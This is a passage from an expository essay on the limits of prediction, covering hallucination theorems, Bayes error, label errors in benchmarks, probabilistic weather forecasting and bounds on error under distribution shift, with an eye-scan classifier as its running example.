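The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions people ask come from the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, but expect even more errors when it fails. They also report that later experiments largely confirm the relationship between errors, the singleton rate and calibration.

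The theorem's assumption about calibration matters most when the theorem is applied to finished products. Suppose the training texts answer 90% of birthday questions and decline the other 10%, and a model always replies "I don't know". The model never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated, with a δ of 0.9, so the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero, which any error rate satisfies. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later stages of training optimize for other objectives and can make δ large.

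The 2025 version from OpenAI therefore has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been through pretraining. The passage describes a simple system that never hallucinates. The system answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, says in a talk that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

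A model that says "I don't know" when asked for a birthday missing from its training data avoids a false answer, but it isn't perfectly accurate because it hasn't given the right one. So the argument from finite data succeeds for facts that follow no pattern. If people ask about such facts when the training data omits them and the model can't look them up, it could answer every question correctly only by extraordinary luck.

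The argument doesn't apply when there are few enough facts for the training data to cover them all. Capitals of countries are as arbitrary as birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues point out that language models rarely hallucinate these capitals, which appear repeatedly in the training data. If there were 200 capitals and each example named one at random, about 2,000 examples would include all 200 with 99% probability.

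Errors can also have causes other than a lack of data. References to books and articles tend to appear in many places, so few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet language models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also give an example in which no amount of data would help. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in the same two words. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. *Where Does Prediction Error Come From When the Data Is Perfect?* lists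 five sources of error that can affect predictions even when an analyst has large random samples from the right distribution. One is finite-sample error, and another is a hypothesis class that doesn't contain the right rule, as in the trigram example.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems don't show

David Wolpert, who proved some of the original no-free-lunch theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who use the same set of favourite algorithms in different ways. It argues that there is no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's, even if one always chooses the algorithm that did best on held-out data and the other always chooses the one that did worst.

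Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion. The average gives equal weight to every way the world could be, including those in which the labels follow no pattern. Under that assumption, however many bowls of oatmeal someone has tasted, the chance that the next kind is tasty is still 50%. The assumption rules out learning from the start, and they think it is up to Wolpert to justify that assumption. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise says that learning has a chance only if one excludes such artificial cases.

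They accept the weaker claim that no algorithm that takes only data as input performs well in every situation where some other algorithm would. But many standard learning algorithms also take a hypothesis class, which a person chooses for the problem. We can fairly expect such an algorithm to do as well as possible with the class it is given. If the class is wrong, the fault lies with the person's choice and not with the algorithm.

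Another of their examples shows that the theorems imply little about whether perfect prediction is possible. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, using only what happened on previous days. Three breakfasts, each tasty or not, can occur in eight possible sequences. Every prediction method, including always predicting "tasty", is right every time for exactly one sequence and wrong every time for exactly one other. So any method can predict perfectly in a world that happens to match its predictions.

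### When finite data are enough

If the hypothesis class is small or has enough structure, a few training examples can determine the right label for every input. Parity is a standard example. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm has to find the secret set.

Take strings of three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the positions in the secret set and 0 for the others. Suppose that 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1 and 111 has the label 0. Counting in a system where 1 + 1 = 0, this gives

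s₁ + s₂ = 1
s₂ + s₃ = 1
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The first and third equations give s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The secret set is therefore the first and third positions, and the algorithm can label all eight strings correctly, including the five that were not in its training data.

The same method works for strings of any length. With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible strings and as many possible secret sets. 100 examples are enough to identify the right set if they are independent, meaning that no example is the sum of some of the others. A sample of 110 random strings has a more than 99.9% chance of including 100 independent ones. The model is then correct on every possible string, even though it was trained on a tiny fraction of them.

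This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the algorithm was told in advance that the rule was a parity. There are 256 ways to label the eight strings of three bits, but only eight of them are parity rules. Three independent examples leave only one possible parity rule, but they would leave 32 possible labelings if the rule could be anything. The method also needs the parity assumption to be true and the labels to be correct. If one of the 100 labels is wrong, the equations still have a solution, but it gives the wrong secret set.

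### Networks that learn modular addition

Neural networks can find an exact rule without being told its form. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The complete addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Small networks trained on part of such a table have filled in almost all the rest correctly, sometimes long after memorising the part they trained on. This delayed success is known as grokking. Researchers who examined some of these networks found that the networks represent the numbers as angles and add them using sines and cosines.

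How much data someone needs to work out this table depends on what they already know. If they know that each entry has the form ax + by, modulo 113, they can find a and b from the two entries for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they know only that the entries are numbers below 113, they need to see every entry.

A network falls between these two cases. Suppose it trains on 4,000 entries. The other 8,769 could contain any numbers without contradicting the training data, and a large enough network could represent many of these alternative tables. If the network still learns real addition, that is because the training method favours regular solutions and addition happens to be regular. If the table had been filled with random numbers, the same network would have memorised its 4,000 entries and been right about the rest only by chance. Researchers can also check all 12,769 entries, because the table is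 finite and they know the right answers.

### Exact learning

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that researchers should aim for perfection on tasks like these. Ordinary statistical learning tries to make the average loss over some distribution small. Exact learning, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, requires the right answer for every possible input. György and colleagues express this as making the loss small on the worst input:

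sup over x of E[ loss(x, Y) ]

Here, sup is the least upper bound over all inputs x, and the average is over the labels Y that x can have. If a program gets one sum in a billion wrong, its average error rate is a billionth, but its worst-case loss is 1, the same as for a program that gets every sum wrong. A model is exact if and only if it performs perfectly on every distribution of inputs, so an exact model would stay accurate if the kind of questions people ask changed.

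György and colleagues don't think current training methods reliably achieve this. They describe experiments on addition and multiplication in which transformers, the networks behind large language models, never generalised perfectly to longer numbers. In another experiment they cite, transformers performed perfectly on new examples from the training distribution of a simple reasoning problem, but did no better than chance on examples from a different distribution. The networks could represent the right rule, so training must have settled on a different one that happened to work on the examples. György and colleagues also prove that, even for some very simple rules, statistical methods fail in this way unless someone tailors the method and the data to the task or supplies an enormous number of examples. They acknowledge that newer models often avoid the failures people report, but say people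 keep finding new ones of the same kind.

They are still confident that exact learning is possible for deductive reasoning, where the rules are clear and formal systems already make no mistakes. But they say that generalising to all possible data is clearly impossible when data alone define the solution, as in image and speech recognition. Reading eye scans is image recognition, so their optimism about deduction doesn't apply to it.

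### Inevitable or negligible?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that language models can't learn all computable functions, and conclude that they will always hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. Unlike the argument from finite data, this one doesn't depend on how much training data there is.

Such proofs rest on a diagonal argument. In outline, one can list all possible language models, because each is a computer program, and all possible questions. One can then define the truth so that the first model gets the first question wrong, the first two models get the second question wrong, the first three get the third wrong, and so on. Every question still has a right answer, because this excludes only finitely many answers to it. But every model is wrong about infinitely many questions, however it was trained.

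Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute its importance, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If people ask question number i with probability (1/2)ⁱ, the infinitely many questions after the thirtieth together come up less than once in a billion times. They prove that with enough good data the probability of a hallucination can get as close to zero as anyone wants, whatever the correct answers are.

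Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a deliberately simple algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty string for anything else. This works if the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, the training answers are all acceptable, and there are enough of them. Suppose questions use 26 letters and a space, and 99.1% of them are at most ten characters long. To be 98% sure of a hallucination rate below 2%, their formula requires about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ examples. They don't suggest building this system, and they say that practical assumptions about language would reduce the amount of data needed. They say their aim is to show that the diagonal argument can't be what causes hallucinations in practice.

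I find no conflict between the two results, and neither settles whether a model can be perfect.

The argument by Xu and colleagues requires correct answers that someone could choose specifically to make every model fail, and nothing suggests that the facts of eye disease or geography are like that. Suzuki and colleagues bring the error rate close to zero, but if infinitely many questions have some chance of coming up, Rote Memorizer will always lack the answers to some of them. It becomes perfect only if the number of possible questions is finite and its training data happen to include them all.

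### Perfection without a guarantee

The argument still shows that data alone can't guarantee a perfect model. Something else has to narrow down the possible rules, such as knowing that the answer is a parity, or a training method biased toward rules that suit the task. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that a perfect model is unattainable. Parity and the clinic where no patient's reading falls near the cut-off are both counterexamples to that claim.

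The developers of an eye-scan classifier have no short list of rules that they know includes the right one. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the training set, they can't infer that it will make none in the clinic, because other rules fit the same scans and would classify some new patients differently. But a critic can't infer that the classifier must make mistakes either. Eye disease has patterns that birthdays lack, and training might have found a rule that is right for every future patient. To show that it hasn't, the critic would need a further premise about the task, such as that two patients with identical scans can have different diagnoses.

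## The argument from how the task is defined

Mucsányi and colleagues think that even unlimited training data would not produce a model that is always right. They write that tasks are "always defined by humans", meaning that people decide what the model receives as input and which answer counts as correct. As a result, an input often has several possible answers, and a model that has to pick one will sometimes pick the wrong one. If this is true of eye scans, we have the premise that was missing from the argument from finite data.

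### The lowest possible error rate

One example is a picture of a handwritten two-digit number, partly smudged so that it could be 41 or 11. Suppose half of all pictures with this smudge come from a 41 and half from an 11. A model that answers "41" is right half the time, as is one that answers "11" or tosses a coin. More pictures with the same smudge wouldn't help, since about half would have each label.

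The same reasoning works for any task. A model that gives the answer a for the input x is right with probability P(a | x), which can't be higher than the probability of the likeliest answer. If the model picks its answer at random, its chance of being right is a weighted average of these probabilities, and that can't be higher than the largest of them either. So no model can make fewer mistakes on average than the pointwise Bayes predictor from the first section, which always gives the likeliest answer:

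lowest possible error rate = E[ 1 − max P(y | X) ]

Textbooks call this the Bayes error. For the smudged number, it is 50%. If 2% of the pictures have the smudge and the rest are clear, the Bayes error over the whole task is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. A model can beat this rate by luck, but its chance of getting ten smudged pictures right in a row is one in 1,024.

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) expect the minimum possible error rate to be lower for photographs of everyday objects than for medical images, where even trained staff can disagree about the label.

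Usually nobody can calculate the lowest possible error rate, because nobody knows P(y | x). Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, got around this by building artificial datasets. They trained separate image generators for cats, dogs and wild animals, each of which can also compute how likely it was to produce any given picture. Comparing the three likelihoods gives the exact probability of each label. The lowest possible error rate on this dataset is 0.23%. On a similar dataset made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it is about 4%.

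They then trained five classifiers on 50,000 of the generated animal pictures. The best one misclassified 1.97% of new pictures, so most of its errors came from what it had not yet learned and only a small part from the task. In another experiment, increasing the training set from 100 to 40,000 pictures shrank the gap between one network's probabilities and the true ones to a sixth of its original size, but didn't change the uncertainty in the labels. These numbers are for generated pictures, and the limit for real photographs could be higher or lower.

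### Fifty labels for each picture

For real photographs, researchers can ask many people to label the same picture. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which adds 511,400 human judgments of the 10,000 test pictures, or about 50 for each. The low resolution was part of the reason for using CIFAR-10, since people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of clearly different things. Even at this size, people agree on many of the pictures but disagree about some blurry ships and birds.

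Ishida and colleagues used these judgments to estimate the lowest possible error rate. They sorted the ten categories into two groups, took the share of people who chose the less popular group for each picture, and averaged these shares. If 40 of 50 people put a picture in one group, the share for that picture is 20%. One of their groupings, "animals vs. artifacts", puts birds with the planes, cars, ships and trucks. A model that called a bird an animal would be wrong on this task, because the correct answer depends on how people define the task.

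A Vision Transformer, a type of neural network for images, had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum in all four groupings, which seemed impossible. The researchers suspected that it had overfitted to the test pictures, but its error rate was still below the minimum on a fresh set. They found a better explanation in how people had made the labels. The creators of CIFAR-10 searched the web for words such as "ship", shrank the pictures, and then had people remove the mislabelled ones. The labellers for CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten categories.

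Suppose 80% of the CIFAR-10H labellers gave a picture its original label. A model that chooses this label is correct by the original label, but it is wrong 20% of the time when scored against a randomly chosen labeller's answer. When the researchers scored the transformer this way, its error rate was about equal to or slightly above the estimated minimum. So the same pictures can have different minimum error rates, depending on whose answers count as correct. Disagreement among people is also an imperfect measure of ambiguity, because a model may detect details in a tiny picture that people miss.

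In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) found two more ways such estimates can go wrong. One is that too few labels make the estimate too low. One label per picture never shows any disagreement, and two labels for the smudged number agree half the time, so the estimate averages 25% instead of 50%. With 50 labels per picture, the problem almost disappears. For CIFAR-10, they calculate that the estimate is then at most about 0.28 percentage points too low.

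The other mistake is to estimate the lowest achievable error rate from a model's probabilities just because they are calibrated. If half of all patients are ill and every scan shows whether the patient is ill, a model that outputs 50% for everyone is calibrated, but its outputs would suggest that the lowest achievable error rate is 50% instead of zero.

Ishida and colleagues also looked at a task where the only correct answer is what a committee decides. They estimated that the lowest possible error rate in predicting which papers the machine-learning conference ICLR accepts was between 6.8% and 9.6% from 2017 to 2023. They assumed that the person in charge accepts each paper at random, with a probability that depends on the reviewers' scores. If that is roughly right, nobody could always predict the decisions from the scores, because papers with the same scores are sometimes accepted and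 sometimes rejected.

### The desk photograph

Mucsányi and colleagues also describe an ImageNet photograph of a desk with several things on it. Its label is "desk", but "screen", "monitor" and "coffee mug" are also ImageNet categories and would be equally sensible answers. The labeller could give only one, so had to choose arbitrarily. If labellers chose each of the four equally often, the lowest possible error rate for such pictures would be 75%. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that neural networks will never become perfect predictors.

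I think the desk is a weaker example than the smudged number. The person who wrote the number meant either 41 or 11, so one of those answers is false. All four answers about the desk are true, and a model that says "monitor" is wrong only because the test accepts a single label. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet pictures and allowed several for each. Under their rule, a model could be right about the desk every time.

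Errors are unavoidable only when a single answer counts as correct and the input doesn't show which one. A model can avoid errors when a question has many correct answers. If someone asks for a prime number below 10, a model that always says 7 is never wrong, even though 2, 3 and 5 are also correct. Likewise, many pictures fit the caption "crayon drawing of several cute colorful monsters with ice cream cone bodies", and an image generator needs to produce only one.

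### 100% on a flawed test

Some recorded answers are plainly wrong, although so far I have assumed that each is at least possible. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and paid people to check the flagged labels. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set.

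Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures and 33 wrong labels. A model that is always right scores 96.7%, while a model that scores 100% gives 33 wrong answers. A clinic that dropped uncertainty estimates only for models with a perfect score would keep them for the model that makes no mistakes and drop them for the one that makes 33. A model may match the wrong labels because it learned the labellers' habits, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog, or because it saw the test during training.

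Newer tests have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each with a program that checks whether the model's code works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had checks that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a model might pass a faulty check by reproducing a memorized solution.

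Even in mathematics, where problems usually have definite answers, people have to write the problems and record the answers. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a model can get full marks only by giving a wrong answer.

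People can find and correct these wrong labels, unlike the ambiguity of the smudged number, and a perfect model can then score 100%. Until then, the score measures how well the model agrees with the people who made the test.

### Questions nobody can answer

OpenAI gives three reasons why accuracy in real use stays below 100%: the information may be unavailable, a small model may be unable to work out the answer, and the question may be too ambiguous to answer without clarification. Its example of an impossible task is labeling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which it says would always produce errors "no matter how advanced the algorithm". If the photographs give no clue to the date and all 365 birthdays are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

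A small model's limits are not part of the task, because a larger model may be able to find the answer. A model can often resolve an ambiguous question by asking what the user means. Only missing information puts the answer out of reach. For example, a model can't tell from a pet's photograph when it was born, however many photographs of other pets it has seen. Birthdays that appear only once in a model's training data are different, because a model could learn those from a larger collection of text.

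OpenAI's conclusion also depends on scoring that never counts "I don't know" as a right answer. A test could instead accept "this cannot be determined" as the correct answer to an unanswerable question, and a model could then get every question right. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, scores more than 50,000 questions this way because the accompanying text doesn't answer them.

Current training may not lead towards that. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions they should decline, including unanswerable ones, and found that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average. The models tested were those of mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

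### Forecasting with exact equations

The pet's birthday is a fact that the model lacks but someone else may know. In weather forecasting, a model could have the exact laws of the atmosphere and still be unable to predict exactly what will happen. Researchers call this the perfect model scenario. Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable States I*, assumed that the forecaster has the true, deterministic equations and an infinitely long record of past observations. They showed that if the observations contain any noise, the forecaster still can't find the exact current state, only a set of states that can't be told apart from the true one. An accurate forecast therefore has to be a probability distribution over that set.

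A toy example shows why. Suppose the weather is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles every day, dropping any whole number in front of the decimal point, and it rains whenever the number is above 0.5. An instrument shows that today's number is between 0.300 and 0.301. After five days the number must be between 0.600 and 0.632, so it will certainly rain. After nine days the range is 512 times as wide as at the start, running from 0.6 up to 1 and then from 0 to 0.112. If every starting value is equally likely, the chance of rain is 0.4/0.512, or 78%. After ten days the range covers every possible number, and the chance of rain is about one half.

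Older readings add little. An error in yesterday's reading has doubled by today, so if the errors follow a bell curve, that reading gets only a quarter of the weight of today's. The reading from the day before gets a sixteenth. The weights add up to 4/3, so even an endless record narrows the uncertainty about today's number by only 13%. The best possible forecast for the ninth day is a 78% chance of rain. A model limited to "rain" or "no rain" would predict rain and be wrong 22% of the time, even though its equations are exact.

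Real forecasters deal with this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states or vary in other ways. Machine-learned models can now produce ensembles too. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's GenCast, which was more accurate than the leading physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and forecast time. For Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in 2019, GenCast's forecasts covered a wide range of paths a week before landfall and a narrower range as landfall approached. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned ensemble of about 50 forecasts in its regular service since July 2025.

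The average of an ensemble has a smaller typical error than a single member. Suppose the ensemble is reliable, meaning that the actual temperature behaves like one more member, and its members vary with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. One member then has a typical error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 degrees, because both it and the actual temperature vary. The average of 50 members has a typical error of about 2.0 degrees. A single model can match this if its developers train it to minimise the squared error, since the average is the best forecast by that measure. Such a model tends to blur storms, though, because the average of many sharp storms in different places is a weak storm spread over a wide area.

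The average doesn't show the spread. Suppose 15 of 50 ensemble members predict frost, and a fruit grower can protect her trees at a cost of 1 or risk a loss of 10. The most likely outcome is no frost. If she knew only that, she would do nothing, at an expected loss of 3. Knowing that the chance of frost is 30%, she would pay 1 to protect the trees.

### Five sources of error

*Where Does Prediction Error Come From When the Data Is Perfect?* lists five sources of error that remain even with ideal data. Some come from the task and others from the learning method. The table gives an eye-scan example of each source.

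| Source of error | Example | Would unlimited scans of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric variability | Two patients have identical scans, but only one is ill | No |
| Concept-induced inflation | Doctors draw the line between "healthy" and "diseased" in different places | No |
| Hypothesis class misspecification | The model can use only one cut-off, but both very low and very high readings mean disease | No |
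| Asymptotic estimator bias | The method pulls every probability towards 50%, however many patients it has seen | No |
| Finite-sample error | The training set contains too few patients with a rare form of the disease | Yes |

I take "concept-induced inflation" to mean extra uncertainty that comes from how people define what the model should predict. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) describes something similar. For example, how much of the answer is unpredictable depends on whether the model has to predict if someone will have a child or when they will have one.

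The wrong hypothesis class can cause as many errors as an ambiguous task. Suppose 10% of patients have low readings, 10% have high readings, and both groups are ill, while everyone in between is healthy. At best, a model with a single cut-off will misdiagnose one of the two ill groups, so its error rate can't fall below 10%. A model with two cut-offs could diagnose every patient correctly. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly points out that if the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true probabilities, a model will learn the wrong ones even with infinite data and flawless training.

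Estimator bias can lead to bad decisions without changing any answer. If a method averages every probability with 50%, a patient whose true risk is 2% gets a reported risk of 26%. The most likely diagnosis is still "healthy". But under the costs from the first section, the clinic should send a patient with a 2% risk home and refer one with a 26% risk, so it refers this patient unnecessarily.

Only the first two rows of the table are about the task, so an error that remains even with unlimited data doesn't show that the task is ambiguous. The developers may have chosen an unsuitable model or training method.

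### Would a better measurement help?

Someone could object that the smudged number is ambiguous only in that picture. If the number comes from a cheque that also gives the amount in words, reading the words settles whether it is 41 or 11. In general, let z be an extra measurement. For any input x,

max P(y | x) ≤ Σ P(z | x) × max P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the possible results z. The left side is the best possible accuracy without the measurement, and the right side is the best possible average accuracy with it. The inequality holds because a model can always ignore z and answer as before. So extra information never raises the lowest possible error rate, and it often reduces it.

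Mucsányi and colleagues partly agree. They say that the blurry ships in CIFAR-10 became ambiguous when someone shrank the pictures, and that a person looking at the real object would probably have no doubt. Handwriting is their exception, because a badly written 1 can look like a 7 even to someone holding the paper. Gruber and colleagues also think that what counts as irreducible uncertainty depends on what one can measure, and they add that a more flexible network can't make up for missing or badly measured inputs.

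Yan and Rahal argue that, because of this dependence on measurement, we shouldn't call any outcome unpredictable. They point out that measuring epigenetic data, which record chemical marks that affect how genes work, has only recently become practical. Nobody knows what people will be able to measure in future, so we can say only how predictable something is with current data and technology. This is a good reply to the claim that no model could ever assess eyes perfectly, because a different camera or a blood test might separate patients whose scans look identical today.

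Gathering more information doesn't help a model that has to answer now, and the information may not exist yet. Someone's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the election two cycles later, partly because more of the events that may change her mind haven't happened. More precise measurements may also help only a little. In the toy weather example, an instrument that is a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. And under standard quantum mechanics, no measurement can reveal when a particular radium atom will decay.

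Extra measurements also cost money, and we need an uncertainty estimate to know when to pay for them. If 20 of 1,000 pictures are smudged, a bank should check the amount written in words on those 20 cheques. If the model returned only a number for each picture, the bank wouldn't know which 20 to check, and would have to check all 1,000 or none. So the objection is right that people can often remove the ambiguity, but they may need an uncertainty estimate to do it cheaply.

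### When the right output is a probability

If no model can always give the right number for the smudged picture, we could instead define the correct output as the true distribution, 50% for 41 and 50% for 11. A model can get this exactly right every time.

Accuracy can't tell us whether it does. A common alternative is the log loss, which penalises a model by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. Khorasani and colleagues use the fact that the expected log loss splits into two parts:

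expected loss = E[ H(p) ] + E[ KL(p ‖ q) ]

Here p is the true distribution and q is the model's. The entropy, H(p), measures how uncertain the answer really is. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only if they are the same. For the smudged picture, the results are:

| Probability given to 41 | Probability given to 11 | Accuracy of the best guess | Expected log loss |
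|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.20 |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 2.31 |

All three models are right half the time. The first has the lowest possible loss, 0.69, which is the entropy of the answer. Khorasani and colleagues call a model perfect when its divergence is zero. Prijatelj and colleagues similarly describe the perfect predictor as one that adds no uncertainty of its own, though its output may still be uncertain because the labels are.

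The earlier argument that a clinic could delete the confidence from every report doesn't apply to this model, because the probabilities are its answer. Deleting them would leave either nothing or a bare "41" that is wrong half the time. A perfect model of this kind also doesn't need a separate uncertainty estimate, because the largest probability in its output is the probability that its best guess is right.

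Mucsányi and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that correct quantification of uncertainty is "always needed". A program that adds whole numbers correctly doesn't need it, and neither do the chess endgame tables.

Another option is to let the model answer "cannot be determined". For the smudged number this is correct, and the user learns that the picture doesn't show which number it is. The answer is an uncertainty estimate with only two levels, which may be too crude for eye scans. If the model has to say "cannot be determined" whenever there is any chance of disease, it may have to say so for almost every patient, including the one with a 0.1% risk who should go home. The developers could instead have it answer "healthy" whenever the risk is below 5%, but a model that followed this rule perfectly would still send some sick patients home.

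## How differences between training and deployment keep the need alive

If every eye scan settles the diagnosis and training has produced a rule with zero error on the training distribution, the arguments from finite data and ambiguous tasks no longer apply. But the clinic may still differ from the places where the developers got their scans. Rudner and Toner point out that there is no mathematical guarantee of a model's accuracy outside the lab, and Mucsányi and colleagues write that models usually work much worse when conditions change. On this view, perfect results in training and testing are weak evidence about how the model will do at the next clinic, and doctors there still need to know which answers to trust.

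### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | What differs in the clinic | Eye-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | Some scans are more common than before, but each scan has the same chance of disease | The patients are older, and cataracts blur more of the scans |
| Frequency of answers (label shift) | The disease is more or less common, but diseased eyes look the same as before and so do healthy ones | A model from a specialist hospital, where half the patients are ill, moves to a screening centre, where one in ten is |
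| Rule (concept shift) | The same scan has a different right answer | New guidelines count an eye as diseased from six red spots instead of eight |
| New class | Some patients need an answer that never occurred in training | A patient has an eye tumour, but the training set had only healthy eyes and eyes with diabetic retinopathy |

One event can cause several of these changes. A new camera changes the inputs, and it also changes the rule if an orange tint that meant disease on the old camera is normal on the new one.

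György and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs alone can't harm an exact model, meaning one that is right on every possible scan. A change in how common the disease is can't harm it either. If healthy eyes never produce a certain scan, everyone with that scan is ill, whether the disease affects half of the patients or one in a thousand.

A model that is perfect only in its probabilities is less protected when deployment differs from training. If 70% was the right output for the smudged scan at the specialist hospital, where half of the patients are ill, the smudge must be 7/3 times as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones. At the screening centre, the odds of disease are 1 to 9 before the scan and 7 to 27 after it, a probability of about 21%. At the costs used earlier, the clinic should refer this patient, but a model that still outputs 70% would lead it to answer "diseased".

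A change in the rule can make any model wrong. If 3% of patients have six or seven red spots, the new guidelines raise a perfect model's error rate from zero to 3%, even though the scans have not changed. The fifty-move rule showed the same weakness in the chess endgame tables.

A perfect model needs a "none of these" output for inputs from new classes. Rudner and Toner explain that this is hard to train because developers would need examples that represent everything outside the known categories, which they typically don't have.

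### What zero training error guarantees

As the first section's example of a different camera showed, a model with zero error on the training distribution can still be wrong about scans that have no chance of occurring in training. It will be right about every scan in the clinic if each of those scans could also occur in training and would have the same right answer there. This holds because the number of possible digital images is finite, so a model with exactly zero error on the training distribution must be right about every scan that can occur in training. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, treats this situation as a special case of moving a model between distributions and calls it sample bias correction.

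A tiny error rate gives much less protection than an error rate of zero. Suppose a model is always wrong about one kind of scan, which makes up one in a billion scans in the training distribution. Nobody would notice this in testing. If a new camera produces that kind of scan one time in twenty, the error rate rises to 5%.

### A bound on the error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do in deployment. For any rule in the hypothesis class,

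deployment error ≤ training error + D + λ

D measures how far apart the training and deployment distributions are. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in deployment. λ is the training error plus the deployment error of the best shared rule, the single rule for which that sum is lowest.

The bound follows from combining three inequalities. In the clinic, the model's error rate is at most the best shared rule's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D higher in the clinic than in training. In training, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the model's error rate and the best shared rule's error rate.

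When the training error is zero, only D and λ remain in the bound. Suppose the true cut-off for disease is 0.50 in the earlier program, which reduces each scan to a reading between 0 and 1. No training patient has a reading between 0.40 and 0.60, and the training readings are spread evenly over the remaining values. In the clinic, one patient in ten has a reading in that gap. Cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.60 give the same diagnosis for every training patient but different diagnoses for 10% of clinic patients. No other pair of cut-offs has a larger difference between training and the clinic in the share of patients it diagnoses differently, so D is 10%. A cut-off of 0.50 is right in both places, so λ is zero and the bound is 10%. A model with that cut-off makes no mistakes, but one with a cut-off of 0.60 misdiagnoses everyone between 0.50 and 0.60, which is 5% of clinic patients if the readings in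 the gap are spread evenly.

Suppose instead that readings spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both places, but new guidelines move the cut-off in the clinic from 0.50 to 0.45. D is zero because the inputs haven't changed. No cut-off is right in both places, and the lowest possible sum of the two error rates is 5%, so λ is 5%. A model that still uses 0.50 is wrong about exactly 5% of the clinic's patients. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) presents a related bound with one term for the change in inputs and another for the change in the rule, which he calls "posterior drift".

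Developers can estimate D from unlabelled scans, but they need many. With 10,000 scans from each place, they would have to add about 19 percentage points to the bound for it to hold with 95% probability, even if single cut-offs are the only possible rules. With a million scans from each, they would add about 2.3. To estimate λ, they need labelled scans from the clinic, and if they had enough of those, they could measure the error rate directly.

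A large D means that other rules would fit the training distribution about as well as the model but disagree with it in the clinic. It doesn't mean that the model will make mistakes, because the bound is only an upper limit. Experiments are needed to find out how often training picks a bad rule.

### Equal in testing, different in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran such experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Choices that seem not to matter, such as the random seed used in training, determine which of these models the developers get.

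Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D₀

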